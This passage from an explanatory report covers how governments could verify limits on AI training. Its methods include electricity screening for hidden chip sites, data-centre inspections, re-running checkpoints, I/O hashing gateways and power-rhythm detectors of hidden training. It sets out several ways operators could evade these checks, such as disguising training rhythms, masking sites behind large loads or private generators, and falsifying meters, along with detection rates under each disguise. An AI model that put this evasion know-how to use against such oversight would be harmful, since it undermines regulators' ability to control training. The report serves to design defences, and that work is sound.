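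The closest comparison is electricity theft by cannabis growers in British Columbia, who were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that this came from some 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and later compared the power entering each feeder with the total billed to the customers on it. If, hypothetically, 5,000 kilowatts entered a feeder, customers paid for 4,800 and the wires lost 150 as heat, someone would be stealing the other 50. BC Hydro says its smart-meter programme cut theft by more than 80%.

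The comparison of feeders with bills came late in the programme, so it can explain only part of that fall. It also detects only unpaid electricity use. An AI developer who can afford 16 H100s can also pay for the electricity, and the two totals would then match. Utilities have had little reason to question a business that uses a lot of power and pays for it, so a regulator would have to order the search.

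Cryptocurrency mining shows that a government can control its grid and still miss a lot of hidden computing. China moved against mining in 2021 with the help of its state grid company. Cambridge researchers found almost no Bitcoin mining there that August, but in September they found 22.3% of the world total, which they took as a sign of significant underground activity. Iran seized 240,000 mining machines in three years, and an official estimated that about 700,000 were still running. Miners are harder to find than a 16-chip site, though, because they can operate with a single machine that draws about 3 kilowatts. Unlike the sites in a shared training run, they also don't need to cooperate with each other.

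### How many buildings inspectors would have to visit

Undeclared chips may share a meter with a larger business, whose consumption makes theirs less noticeable. In this case, Parshall assumes that screening would reveal any site drawing more than a fifth of the customer's load. A 26-kilowatt site could then go unnoticed only if the customer's load averaged about 128 kilowatts or more. He estimates that the United States has 235,000 such customers, and inspectors would visit a random sample of them.

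Suppose that k of N candidate buildings contain hidden sites, and that inspectors visit m buildings over the whole campaign. Any one hidden site escapes with probability 1 − m/N, and all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − m/N)^k. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, inspectors must bring this down to 0.05, which gives

m = N(1 − 0.05^(1/k)).

Parshall calculates that a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 131 sites of 16 chips if the operator wanted to finish in about two years. With N = 235,000 and k = 131,

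m = 235,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/131)) ≈ 5,300,

or about 2,650 visits a year. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out around 30,000 inspections a year. On average the 5,300 visits would turn up three of the 131 sites. The campaign would have a 78% chance of finding the first by the end of the first year.

Inspectors need fewer visits to find a larger training run, because a larger run needs more sites and they have to find only one. The next table gives Parshall's results for three sizes of run, along with two less favourable cases.

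| Hidden training run | 16-chip sites needed | Visits a year if inspectors know the size of site to look for | Visits a year if they don't | Visits a year if they know the size but overlook the chips half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,100 | 40,000 | 48,200 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,650 | 6,750 | 5,300 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 800 | 530 |

The operator could use fewer, larger sites, but these would be harder to hide because fewer electricity customers use enough power to mask them. A site with 2,048 chips draws 3.3 megawatts, and fewer than a thousand American customers use five times that much. About 330 visits a year would be enough to find it. Completing 10^27 FLOP at a single site within two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, and only about fifty American industrial sites are big enough to mask that load.

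MIRI's draft would also make evasion harder by limiting an unregistered cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Each site must hold a full copy of the model, so the limit keeps the model small, and a small model needs more training to reach the same performance. Parshall calculates that a developer who respected the limit would need 298 sites to match the performance of a 10^26 FLOP run, compared with 131 without the limit. For a 10^27 FLOP run, the number rises from 1,313 to almost 34,000.

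Parshall's two-year deadline assumes that an agreement has slowed AI progress. At today's pace, he estimates that a run longer than about four and a half months isn't worthwhile, because a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms will finish first. The shorter deadline hardly changes the number of visits needed each year. To finish 10^26 FLOP that quickly, the operator would need about 700 sites, so inspectors would need only 1,000 visits to find one of them, which is still about 2,650 a year.

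Random visits work poorly against small training runs. Parshall's table stops at 10^25 FLOP, but MIRI's draft treaty, the strictest, bans runs from 10^24 FLOP. On Parshall's assumptions, two 16-chip sites could reach that threshold in two years. By his formula, inspectors would need to make 182,000 visits in that time, or 91,000 a year. With 30,000 visits a year, they would have a 45% chance of finding either site. Random visits could therefore help to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but would be a poor way to enforce MIRI's ban.

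How high the chance of detection needs to be depends on what the operator stands to gain. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections, that a rational operator cheats only if

probability of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

If an operator would gain nine times as much from success as it would lose from the penalty, only a chance of detection above 90% will deter it. Raising the target from 95% to 99% takes about 1.4 times as many visits. That is a modest increase, but no number of visits would deter an operator who expected a decisive advantage from the model and little punishment.

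### Missed sites, false alarms and private power

Parshall's main figures assume that a visit to the right building always succeeds. But the chips might be switched off or gone when the inspector arrives, or the inspector might mistake them for ordinary servers. He has no data on how often this would happen. Repeat visits may also help less than his calculations imply, since chips that one inspector overlooked may be just as hard for the next to recognise.

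He also assumes that meter screening catches every site that uses more than a fifth of the customer's load. He tested a very simple screen, which looked for a 20% rise in monthly consumption lasting six months, and it missed between 17% and 26% of the sites it should have caught. Inspectors would have to add the customers it wrongly cleared to the pool for random visits, which roughly doubles the work. If visits also failed half the time, detecting a run of 10^26 FLOP would require about 10,600 visits a year, which is still only a third of the number OSHA makes.

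The same screen flagged 17 of 804 meters to which Parshall had added no chips. If that share held across the 943,000 American commercial buildings that average more than 25 kilowatts, inspectors would have about 20,000 false alarms to check in addition to their random visits. A stricter version cut the false alarms by three quarters but missed about half the sites that the simple one had caught. The meters came from only 14 locations, mostly campuses, so the national figure could be quite different. Parshall expects better methods to improve on both results, but nobody has measured by how much.

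The analysis leaves out electricity that never passes through the public grid, and some AI companies already generate their own. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest data centre operating in the United States, has about 770,000 chips and draws nearly a gigawatt from gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, measured the turbines' exhaust with TEMPO, a NASA instrument that maps air pollution over the country every hour. They averaged its readings over two-week periods, aligned them by wind direction, and subtracted the pollution already present before the turbines arrived. The plume first appeared in December 2025. After February 2026, emissions averaged 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, about 19 times what the plant's permit implied.

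Inspectors can use this method to check very large private power plants, and it may work abroad too, since other satellites measure the same gas worldwide. But Gauld and colleagues knew where to look, and they could not have detected emissions at the permitted level of 47 kilograms an hour. At the rate they measured per unit of capacity, a 10-megawatt plant would emit only about 9 kilograms an hour. Pollution data could therefore reveal large sites that ordinary satellite images already show, but not the small ones those images miss.

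### Watching companies at home and rivals abroad

Parshall's method suits a government looking for violations by companies on its own territory. The government can generally trust the utilities' records, because the suspected company doesn't run the meters. Scher and colleagues add that police can pose as sellers of unregistered chips and see who tries to buy. A company running 131 hidden sites would also need its electricians, building staff and server repair technicians to stay silent, and any of them might report it.

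The government would, however, be searching the records of many people who have done nothing wrong. In the example of 10^26 FLOP, all but about three of the 5,300 visits would be to innocent businesses. Parshall points out that American courts give businesses less protection than homes against such searches, and a threshold of 25 kilowatts would exclude practically every household. But thresholds can fall. According to court filings in a lawsuit against Sacramento's utility, the consumption that led it to report a customer to the police fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month to 2,800 between 2014 and 2023. An AI inspectorate would also face pressure to lower its threshold, since better algorithms would let smaller sites do the same work.

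A rival government would find it much harder to detect a hidden site run by the state itself, because that state could falsify the meter readings and keep inspectors out of the building. Random visits work only if a building with a hidden site is as likely to be visited as any other, which isn't the case if the state can declare some buildings off limits.

Inspectors could recover part of what they lost by installing their own meters at substations. A distribution substation typically handles between 10 and 100 megawatts, so a 10-megawatt site would account for at least a tenth of its load, and the inspected state would have to explain who was using the power. A 16-chip site would be far too small to notice. The meters would also give foreigners a record of activity at arms factories and military bases, which few governments would accept. Substation meters would not detect a site that ran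 on its own generators.

Without such meters, a rival would have to rely mainly on satellites and intelligence, and it might miss even a site with 100,000 H100s. At 40% of full speed, such a site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit in MIRI's proposed ban, in 29 days. A site with 10,000 H100s could do it in under ten months.

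## Inspecting declared data centres and re-running their work

Inspectors can go inside a declared facility, so they don't have to infer its contents from its cooling towers or electricity bills. But they can learn almost nothing about what an AI server is computing by standing next to it. They would therefore count and secure the machines first, and then check what the machines had done, using equipment and records that the operator couldn't secretly alter.

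### Counting the chips and watching the building

The operator's declaration would list every chip by serial number, show where each server is and how the servers are cabled together, and describe the jobs the chips have run. Inspectors would compare the declaration with what they found in the building. In a facility with 10,000 H100s, they would have 1,250 servers to check if each held eight chips. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start immediately, because counting chips and installing cameras requires only permission to enter and no new technology.

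The count goes out of date as soon as somebody moves a server. To avoid recounting everything at each visit, inspectors could put numbered seals on the racks and install cameras that cover the doors and aisles. Baker and colleagues suggest cameras like those of the IAEA, which reveal tampering and which inspectors check on site. They also suggest comparing each building with its plans, starting during construction, as the IAEA does, to make sure it has no hidden room for undeclared chips. Chips also break down, so inspectors would have to record each one that leaves for repair or disposal.

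Seals and cameras may not be enough against a state. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that a highly capable government hasn't tampered with a device it could reach unobserved. The paper therefore calls for continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, everyone who enters, and the devices they handle inside. Sensors would also detect unusual radio or sound signals from the servers and send the inspector only an alarm. Inspectors would check random samples of the seals and sensors. Neither side would trust a chip made by the other, even after examining it.

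The operator has reason to worry about spies among the inspectors. In nuclear arms control, host representatives accompany inspectors throughout a visit, and Baker and colleagues expect this to work for data centres too. Cankaya adds that an operator could insist on teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch each other.

Idle chips are the simplest to check. If an operator says 2,000 of its chips are not in use, inspectors can watch its staff unplug the power and network cables, and then seal the racks. A power meter would show if anyone switched the servers back on between visits. The operator doesn't have to reveal any code or data, and the inspectors don't have to examine any work from those chips.

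### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues sort the possible evidence into six layers. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, so that a regime that used several would still work if one failed.

| Layer | Source of the evidence | Hardware it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in AI chips | signed records that chips make of their own work | the operator's AI chips |
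| 2. Network taps | data passing between machines | separate devices that both sides have examined |
| 3. Analogue sensors | physical measurements such as power use, combined with re-running of declared jobs | separate sensors and trusted computers |
| 4. Whistleblower programmes | employees who report a violation | none |
| 5. Interviews | employees' answers to inspectors | none |
| 6. National intelligence | informants, intercepted communications and hacking | the watching state's own equipment |

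Only the first layer relies on the operator's AI chips to record their own activity. These chips could provide the most detailed information about their work, but their security has a poor record. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting data and checking a machine's software. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after making a chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

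Taps and sensors avoid some of this trouble because engineers can design them for security alone and attach them to chips already in use. Both governments could agree on one simple design, publish it, and take random units apart to check for additions. But precise monitoring might require one device for every chip, which means millions. One per rack would be cheaper but less exact. The second and third layers are less independent of each other than they appear in the table, since both may send their data to the same kind of trusted computer for analysis, and a flaw in that computer would weaken both.

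### Recording what passes through the cables

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable without interrupting it. Taps between individual chips would give inspectors the most information, but those links run through proprietary parts, some of which are in the same package as the chip. Baker and colleagues say that manufacturers would have to redesign this hardware before anyone could tap all the links. If the operator encrypts the traffic, inspectors also need a way to have it decrypted.

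The cables that connect a data centre to the outside world are easier to reach. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would record everything passing through them without showing the inspector any of it. The gateway would use hashes, which are short codes calculated from pieces of data. The same data always produce the same hash, changing a single letter produces a completely different one, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the data.

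As data entered or left the building, the gateway would send the inspector a hash of it, and the operator would store the data. Weeks later, the inspector could pick any hash and require the operator to take the matching data to a secure facility for examination. If the operator had altered the data, the hash would no longer match. The gateway would also standardise features of the traffic, such as its timing, that could otherwise carry hidden messages.

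The inspector would calculate the hashes on its own hardware, which it would trust. The operator would check that hardware using an optical splitter, a passive component that divides the light in a fibre, to get an exact copy of everything the inspector received. The operator could then recalculate the hashes to confirm that no customer data had gone out with them, so neither government would need to trust a processor made by the other.

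Storage could become expensive. A link of 100 gigabits per second running at full capacity would carry about 1,080 terabytes a day, or 97 petabytes over 90 days. A site that mainly exchanges text with users would need far less storage, and this is the kind of traffic the gateway is designed for.

Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway would not directly prevent an undeclared job. It would make the results hard to get out of the data centre, provided that guards ensured it had no other connection. A forbidden model could therefore sit inside for some time before there was any sign of it in the traffic.

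### Repeating a training run in pieces

Records of traffic and jobs are useful only if inspectors can tell whether they are true. The basic method comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model from the company DeepMind. Shavit asked how a country could check another's training runs without watching them as they happened. The answer was to have the operator keep enough information for somebody else to repeat any part of the run:

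1. During training, the operator regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights at that moment. It also keeps the code, the settings and the data that it used between checkpoints.
2. It gives the inspector hashes of all these records. From then on, it can't change them without the inspector noticing.
3. The inspector chooses some of the intervals between checkpoints at random.
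4. Trusted computers load the checkpoint from the start of each chosen interval and repeat the training with the same code and data.
5. The inspector compares the resulting weights with the operator's next checkpoint.

The operator has to commit to its records before it knows which intervals the inspector will choose, so any false one might be picked. Take the earlier example of 10,000 H100s running for 100 days. If the operator saves a checkpoint every 15 minutes, the run has 9,600 intervals. Suppose that 1% of them, or 96, are false, and that the inspector always recognises a mismatch. The probability that 300 random checks find at least one is

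1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

Those 300 checks would repeat about 3% of the run. A trusted cluster of 320 H100s could finish them in 98 days, and at 2025 prices its chips would cost about $10 million, compared with $310 million for the operator's. The operator would also have to store the checkpoints. For a model with 100 billion weights, each could take about 1.4 terabytes, including the extra numbers needed to resume training, so the full set would take about 13 petabytes. Shorter intervals would reduce the computing needed for each check but increase the storage.

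The number of checks needed depends on the share of records that are false, and in a larger data centre a smaller share is enough for a violation. A site with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's proposed ban, with 0.29% of its work over 100 days. Inspectors would then need about 1,030 checks for the same 95% chance of finding a false record, and twice as many if they recognised only half the mismatches.

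Inference is easier to divide up, because each check can cover a single answer to a user. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many requests the site handles.

Shavit also wanted evidence from the chips. Their firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory, and inspectors would later take a sample of chips and ask the operator which declared run each snapshot came from. If an undeclared run had used a tenth of the chips, a random sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those chips. This check could reveal a run that the operator had left out of its records, but, as in the first layer, inspectors would have to trust the operator's chips.

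### Honest work that doesn't repeat exactly

When an inspector re-runs an honest operator's work, the results may not match. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with which part of the chip finishes first. During training, each step builds on the last, so small differences can grow.

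Inspectors could accept results that are close enough to their own, but this would leave room for false ones. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on checking that servers do only inference, puts that room at about 1% of a server's output with current prototypes. According to the essay, inspectors who relied on this check alone would need to reduce that share to below 0.01%.

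The other option is to make the work repeatable. Operators can choose software that always adds numbers in the same order, and some inference software already does. Training is harder to repeat exactly because the mathematical libraries, the operator's own programs, the communication between chips and the supply of data would all have to behave identically each time, and a software update could change how any of them behaves. An operator that had to freeze its software for inspections would also be slower to adopt improvements.

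Even rare mismatches would cause false alarms. If one honest interval in a thousand failed to match, an inspector who made 300 checks would have a 26% chance of at least one. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the inspector treated every technical fault as cheating, but that routinely excusing faults would give a cheater an alibi. Before inspections began, both sides would have to test the system to learn which errors were normal and agree on how to investigate the rest.

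A match isn't conclusive either. Baker and colleagues note that an operator might be able to fake records of work it never did that would still pass the re-running test. They list tests to detect such fakes among the unsolved research problems.

### Keeping the model secret

Whoever re-runs the work needs the weights, the code and the data, which are what the operator most wants to protect. If a rival saw them, a company could lose a large investment and a government might lose a military advantage.

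One answer is a cluster that the two sides guard in different ways. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspector supplies and runs the computers, while the operator controls the room around them. The operator blocks outside connections and radio signals, searches people as they leave, and lets only an agreed amount of information out. In the simplest case, that information would be a yes or no on whether the records matched.

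How much information leaves the data centre depends on who or what does the checking. A fixed program can be designed to reveal very little, but its designers have to foresee every kind of violation. A human inspector can investigate anything odd. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests letting a representative of the inspecting side view data in a controlled room, under the operator's supervision, and take away only what they can remember. That protects the model's weights, since nobody can memorise 100 billion numbers, but a valuable training method may be simple enough to remember. Baker and colleagues also consider AI inspectors, which could investigate as a person would and then have their memory erased, but they are unsure when AI will be reliable enough.

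Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, might replace the shared cluster. They would let the operator prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights. These proofs are slow to compute. One system, zkLLM, takes about 13 minutes on a single chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a hundred chips could produce almost 11,000 proofs a day, which is plenty for random checks. But leading models are many times larger, and most existing systems can't handle a full training run. Cankaya treats these proofs as a backup plan in case the technology matures.

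The inspector also has to trust its own computers. To repeat work closely, it may want to use the operator's type of chip, but that chip may come from the operator's country. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could convert its code to run on the inspector's chips. The inspector could also simulate the foreign chip on hardware it trusts, but one expert they interviewed warned that this would take around 10,000 times as much computing, so it would be practical only for very small tests.

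### Work missing from the record

Re-running declared jobs can confirm that they are genuine, but it reveals nothing about jobs the operator left out. Inspectors therefore also have to show that the declared jobs account for nearly all of the chips' time.

Inspectors could re-run a sample of the declared jobs, measure how much chip time each takes, and use the results to estimate the total for all declared jobs at the site. If those jobs should have taken 80% of the available chip time and the chips were busy throughout, the operator would have to explain the other 20%. Measurements of power use could help show how busy the chips were.

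*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that inspectors would need to account for more than 95% of the computing on inference servers. Accounting for that much might be enough to slow the largest training projects, but it would not enforce a low limit on training compute. At a site with 10,000 H100s, 5% of the chip time over 90 days would provide about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than MIRI's draft would permit for any training run.

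Inspectors could also check that a server's memory holds no undeclared model. They would have the operator fill the memory with random-looking data that the inspectors could reproduce, then demand randomly chosen pieces at short notice. A server that replied quickly enough would have to be storing the data, leaving no room for an undeclared model. The operator would then reload the approved model and resume work.

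The test has to cover almost all of the memory, because a small model could fit in a tiny untested part. A rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each has 19,200 gigabytes of memory, and a 1-gigabyte model would take up only about 0.005% of it. According to the essay, this check is probably impractical, partly because inspectors may not know about every piece of memory in the machine.

### What engineers have built so far

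Most of this equipment exists only as designs or early prototypes. Baker and colleagues know of a limited, open-source system from 2023 in which computers produce certificates showing how they made a model, but an operator could still withhold a certificate. They also report that the field had little money, with $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on guarantee processors and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware controls more generally.

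Engineers have tested re-running mainly on inference, and the 1% margin comes from those prototypes. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* originally concluded that nobody had shown any of its main methods working to the standard required. Its author was more optimistic in a later note, and expected prototypes of at least some of the methods within a few months. The two that looked workable were re-running a server's output and checking that declared work accounts for the server's memory. Cankaya's paper links to a first test of memory wipes, carried out by the engineering company Amodo Design.

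Cankaya and colleagues have not built their gateway. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts. They want the design to work at sites with 100,000 chips or more, but a demonstration on a laboratory network would not show that it can. They want a complete monitoring system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 10,000 H100s, those limits would be $31 million and $3.1 million.

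More people have begun to work on the problem. About 40 people attended an early workshop on treaty verification initiated by the Future of Life Institute (Cankaya, *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*). In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss re-running work, sensors and cryptographic proofs (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) still described those building the technology as a small group.

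The next step would be a trial at a working data centre, where inspectors would have to deal with customers' traffic, broken chips and frequent software changes. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes with companies or government AI institutes, then attempts by leading security experts to defeat the equipment, before anyone mass-produces it.

### Switching the chips off

If governments needed an agreement before this equipment was ready, they could switch chips off. Inspectors would use the same procedure as for idle hardware. A sealed rack with no power can't train or run a model, so inspectors would not have to repeat calculations, protect secret models or decide whether a job was training or inference.

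A less drastic measure would be to unplug the fast cables between racks and leave slower ones in place. Like some proposals for chip controls, this would limit the links between chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests replacing connections of about 400 gigabytes per second with ones of 100 megabytes per second, which are 4,000 times slower. It also warns that slower links alone might do little to hold back reinforcement learning, which needs less communication than other training. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could check limits of this kind without seeing any code.

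A full shutdown would be much more expensive. At the 2025 price of an H100, the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count would have cost roughly $630 billion. Over an assumed working life of five years, that is about $125 billion for each year the chips stood idle. The figure leaves out the buildings, lost sales, and the losses of hospitals, companies and governments that had come to depend on AI. Governments could reduce the cost by switching off only some chips, but they would then need to check the work done on the rest.

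An operator could also reverse a shutdown quickly. Once the power was back on, 10,000 H100s could reach MIRI's limit in three days. Checking the seals every three months would be far too slow to catch this, so inspectors would need staff on site or an alarm that the operator couldn't silence.

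## Detecting hidden training from electrical measurements

If governments let the chips keep running, inspectors need a way to detect training runs that the operator has left out of its records. Chips draw power whenever they compute, and inspectors can measure that power with their own equipment. They would look mainly for the regular rise and fall in a data centre's power use that training causes and inference normally doesn't.

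### Why training has a rhythm

Chips that train one model together have to keep exchanging their adjustments to its weights, so they work in step. They use a lot of power while they calculate and less while they wait for the exchange to finish. The power use of the whole building therefore rises and falls, often about once a second.

The swings can be enormous. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts an H100's power at 700 watts under full load and about 100 watts when idle, with a tenth of the supply lost on the way to the chip. If 100,000 of them go from full load to idle together, the change at the grid connection is

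100,000 × (700 − 100) W ÷ 0.9 ≈ 67 MW,

or roughly what 55,000 American homes use. Chips don't always drop that far. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on softening these swings, says large clusters may shed 80% to 95% of their load within a fraction of a second, but a model that Ko and Zhu published in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) assumes a typical dip of about 30%.

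Grid engineers have found the pattern by accident. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a year of measurements by the American utility Dominion contained a cycle of about 0.4 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second), which was at first mistaken for a grid stability problem.

Inference has no such shared cycle, because users send requests at random moments and the software on each server adds new requests and drops finished ones at every step. The servers work independently, so the changes in their power draw largely cancel out. If 10,000 chips each vary by 200 watts, their total varies by 2 megawatts when they vary together, but by only 20 kilowatts when they vary independently. Independent variation grows only with the square root of the number of chips, which gives 200 × √10,000 watts.

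### Four studies in six months

In April 2026 Ansari could find no published study of how often inspectors using power measurements would mistake other work for training. Four studies of training detection soon followed. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the sensors already built into AI chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of a single chip. In October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter for an entire data centre. A month later, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) compared the current of a single real chip with recordings of permitted work.

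| Study | Measurement | Data | Without disguise | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, June | nine built-in sensors, once a second | about 117 chip-hours on nine Nvidia models | 98.2% of recordings sorted correctly | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, September | current to one chip, 10 million times a second | 1,610 five-second recordings | 97% sorted correctly | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with a second test |
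| Kimpson and colleagues, October | power of a data centre, 20 times a second | simulated | at least 96% of training detected | 27% of five-minute periods; 87% of runs within a day |
| Kimpson, November | current to one chip, 200,000 times a second | 23.4 hours of recordings | at least 99.9% of training detected | at least 99.9%; all 188 hidden episodes |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the studies tested different ways of disguising training, and the first two accuracy figures also count how often the detector correctly recognised work that wasn't training.

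### Sensors on the chip and on its cable

Rahman and Tajdari's nine sensors measure properties including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Their detector is a random forest, which combines the classifications of 400 decision trees, each of which classifies a recording using a series of yes-or-no tests. It wrongly labelled about 3% of non-training work as training.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the detector on them, ending with 20 families of disguise. The detector always caught disguises it had been trained on, and its accuracy on new kinds averaged about 95%. Accuracy was lowest, from 43% to 87%, when the evader could study the detector's inner workings, which they compare to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its software.

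Training is hard to disguise partly because it needs extra energy. To answer a question, a model passes data forward through its weights once. Training also requires a backward pass to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. An operator can spread out the extra energy use or reduce it by training less, but can't eliminate it.

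Training on several chips at once was easier to detect, at 99.6% or better, because the traffic between the chips provided more clues. This is encouraging because a forbidden run would need far more than one chip. However, the experiments used at most eight chips in one machine.

The bigger weakness is that the readings, like signed usage reports, depend on tamper-resistant hardware to stop the operator from falsifying them.

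Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this dependence by measuring the current outside the chip. They recorded an H200, a newer chip than the H100, while it ran 17 open models and 25 jobs unrelated to AI. A single chip doesn't have to wait to exchange data with other chips, but it still has to write the new weights to memory at the end of each training step. Memory speed limits how fast it can do this, so the current briefly dips. This dip was the clearest sign of training in their recordings.

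Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, each time with a detector trained only on the other three. It caught three at least 99% of the time. For the fourth, detection ranged from 48% to 88%, because so little of each recording showed any learning. A second test that looked specifically for the dip raised this to at least 98%. They set the second test's threshold to avoid any extra false alarms on their ordinary recordings, so the lack of them there is weak evidence of how the test would perform elsewhere.

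Some evidence already suggests that these detectors don't transfer well. Kimpson tried the two published versions on his own recordings from the same type of chip. The version trained on disguises labelled every recording of a model reading prompts as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time, but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. An inspector relying on the published 97% would not have expected either failure.

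Fast probes could also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used physical measurements to recover the designs and even the weights of neural networks, so an operator may object more to a probe on every chip than to a slow meter on the building. The probe could be much slower than theirs, though. When they reduced the number of readings 256-fold, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%.

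### Following a rhythm that drifts

A meter for the whole building would be easier to install and protect than thousands of probes, and the rhythm of large-scale training should be strong in its readings. The frequency of that rhythm changes during a real run, which makes it harder to detect by the obvious method of looking for a peak at one frequency. Every training cycle has to wait for the slowest chip, so an overheated chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds or hours.

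Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method that engineers developed for sonar and physicists later used to search for gravitational waves. It works in four steps:

1. Cut five minutes of meter readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. Find the path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies without jumping about.
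4. Raise an alarm if the path's score is above a threshold.

If S is the strength of the variation at the path's frequency in a frame and M is the median strength in that frame, the score is

V = (sum of ln(S ÷ M) over all 36 frames − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ 36.

A frequency ten times as strong as the median scores ln 10, or about 2.3 points. If the rhythm shifted by one step in every frame, the path following it would still score about 1.3. Inference also produces strong frequencies, but they change from one frame to the next, so a path must either include weak frequencies or make jumps that lower its score. In Kimpson and colleagues' example, the best path through inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of 0.91.

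There are 23^36 possible paths, far too many to try one by one, so the tracker uses the Viterbi algorithm, after which it is named. At each frame, the algorithm keeps only the best path to each frequency.

With a threshold that gave false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods, the tracker detected every undisguised run whose rhythm drifted moderately and 96% of those that drifted most. A test for a peak at a fixed frequency found 98% of perfectly steady runs, but only 23% of runs with moderate drift.

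The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 32% when readings were averaged over a full second, because that smooths away a one-second rhythm. Utilities' smart meters are far too slow, so Parshall's search of the wider grid for the same rhythm would need faster meters.

### The data came from a simulation

All of the power readings in the October study came from a computer model. No inspector has yet used the tracker on a real data centre, so its detection rates should carry much less weight than if they had been measured at one.

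The training side of the simulation, at least, rests on measurements, through Ko and Zhu's model, in which the chips spend 55% to 80% of each cycle computing. Ko and Zhu said the model's output resembled public power recordings and matched the experience of data-centre engineers, but they couldn't check it numerically because companies keep measurements from whole facilities private. Ko and Zhu had no model of inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own from what is known about the software and haven't compared it with real readings. They deliberately made inference noisy, which should make the test harder, but real inference may differ in ways they didn't think of.

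Real training runs can have slower power cycles than the simulated ones. The simulated runs repeat between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second, and the tracker searches from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* reports that measured swings repeat anywhere from once a second to once every few tens of seconds. A run with a five-second cycle has a basic frequency of 0.2 Hz, which is below the tracker's range. Kimpson and colleagues say inspectors could search lower frequencies by using longer frames, but their published detection rates don't cover runs with such long cycles.

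Other sources can also produce a rhythm. The power management of a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, created one between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads with similar rhythms, including inference with regularly timed requests and a control system switching power up and down. Their detectors labelled each of them as training at least 97% of the time. Inspectors could keep a list of harmless rhythms at each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments, but they would have to guard against an operator disguising training as one of the listed rhythms.

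The tracker also can't distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one. If an agreement allowed small runs at a site, inspectors would need other evidence to find out which run the tracker had detected and how large it was.

### What it costs to hide

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight kinds of disguise, each at several strengths, for 46 cases in total. The tracker detected at least 95% of the training in 43 of them. The most effective disguise made the amount of work in each cycle very uneven, and its strongest form hid 73% of the five-minute periods.

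A training run lasts much longer than five minutes, so inspectors can add up weak evidence. Kimpson and colleagues gave each period a value p, the share of periods without hidden training that would score at least as high. They converted it to

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

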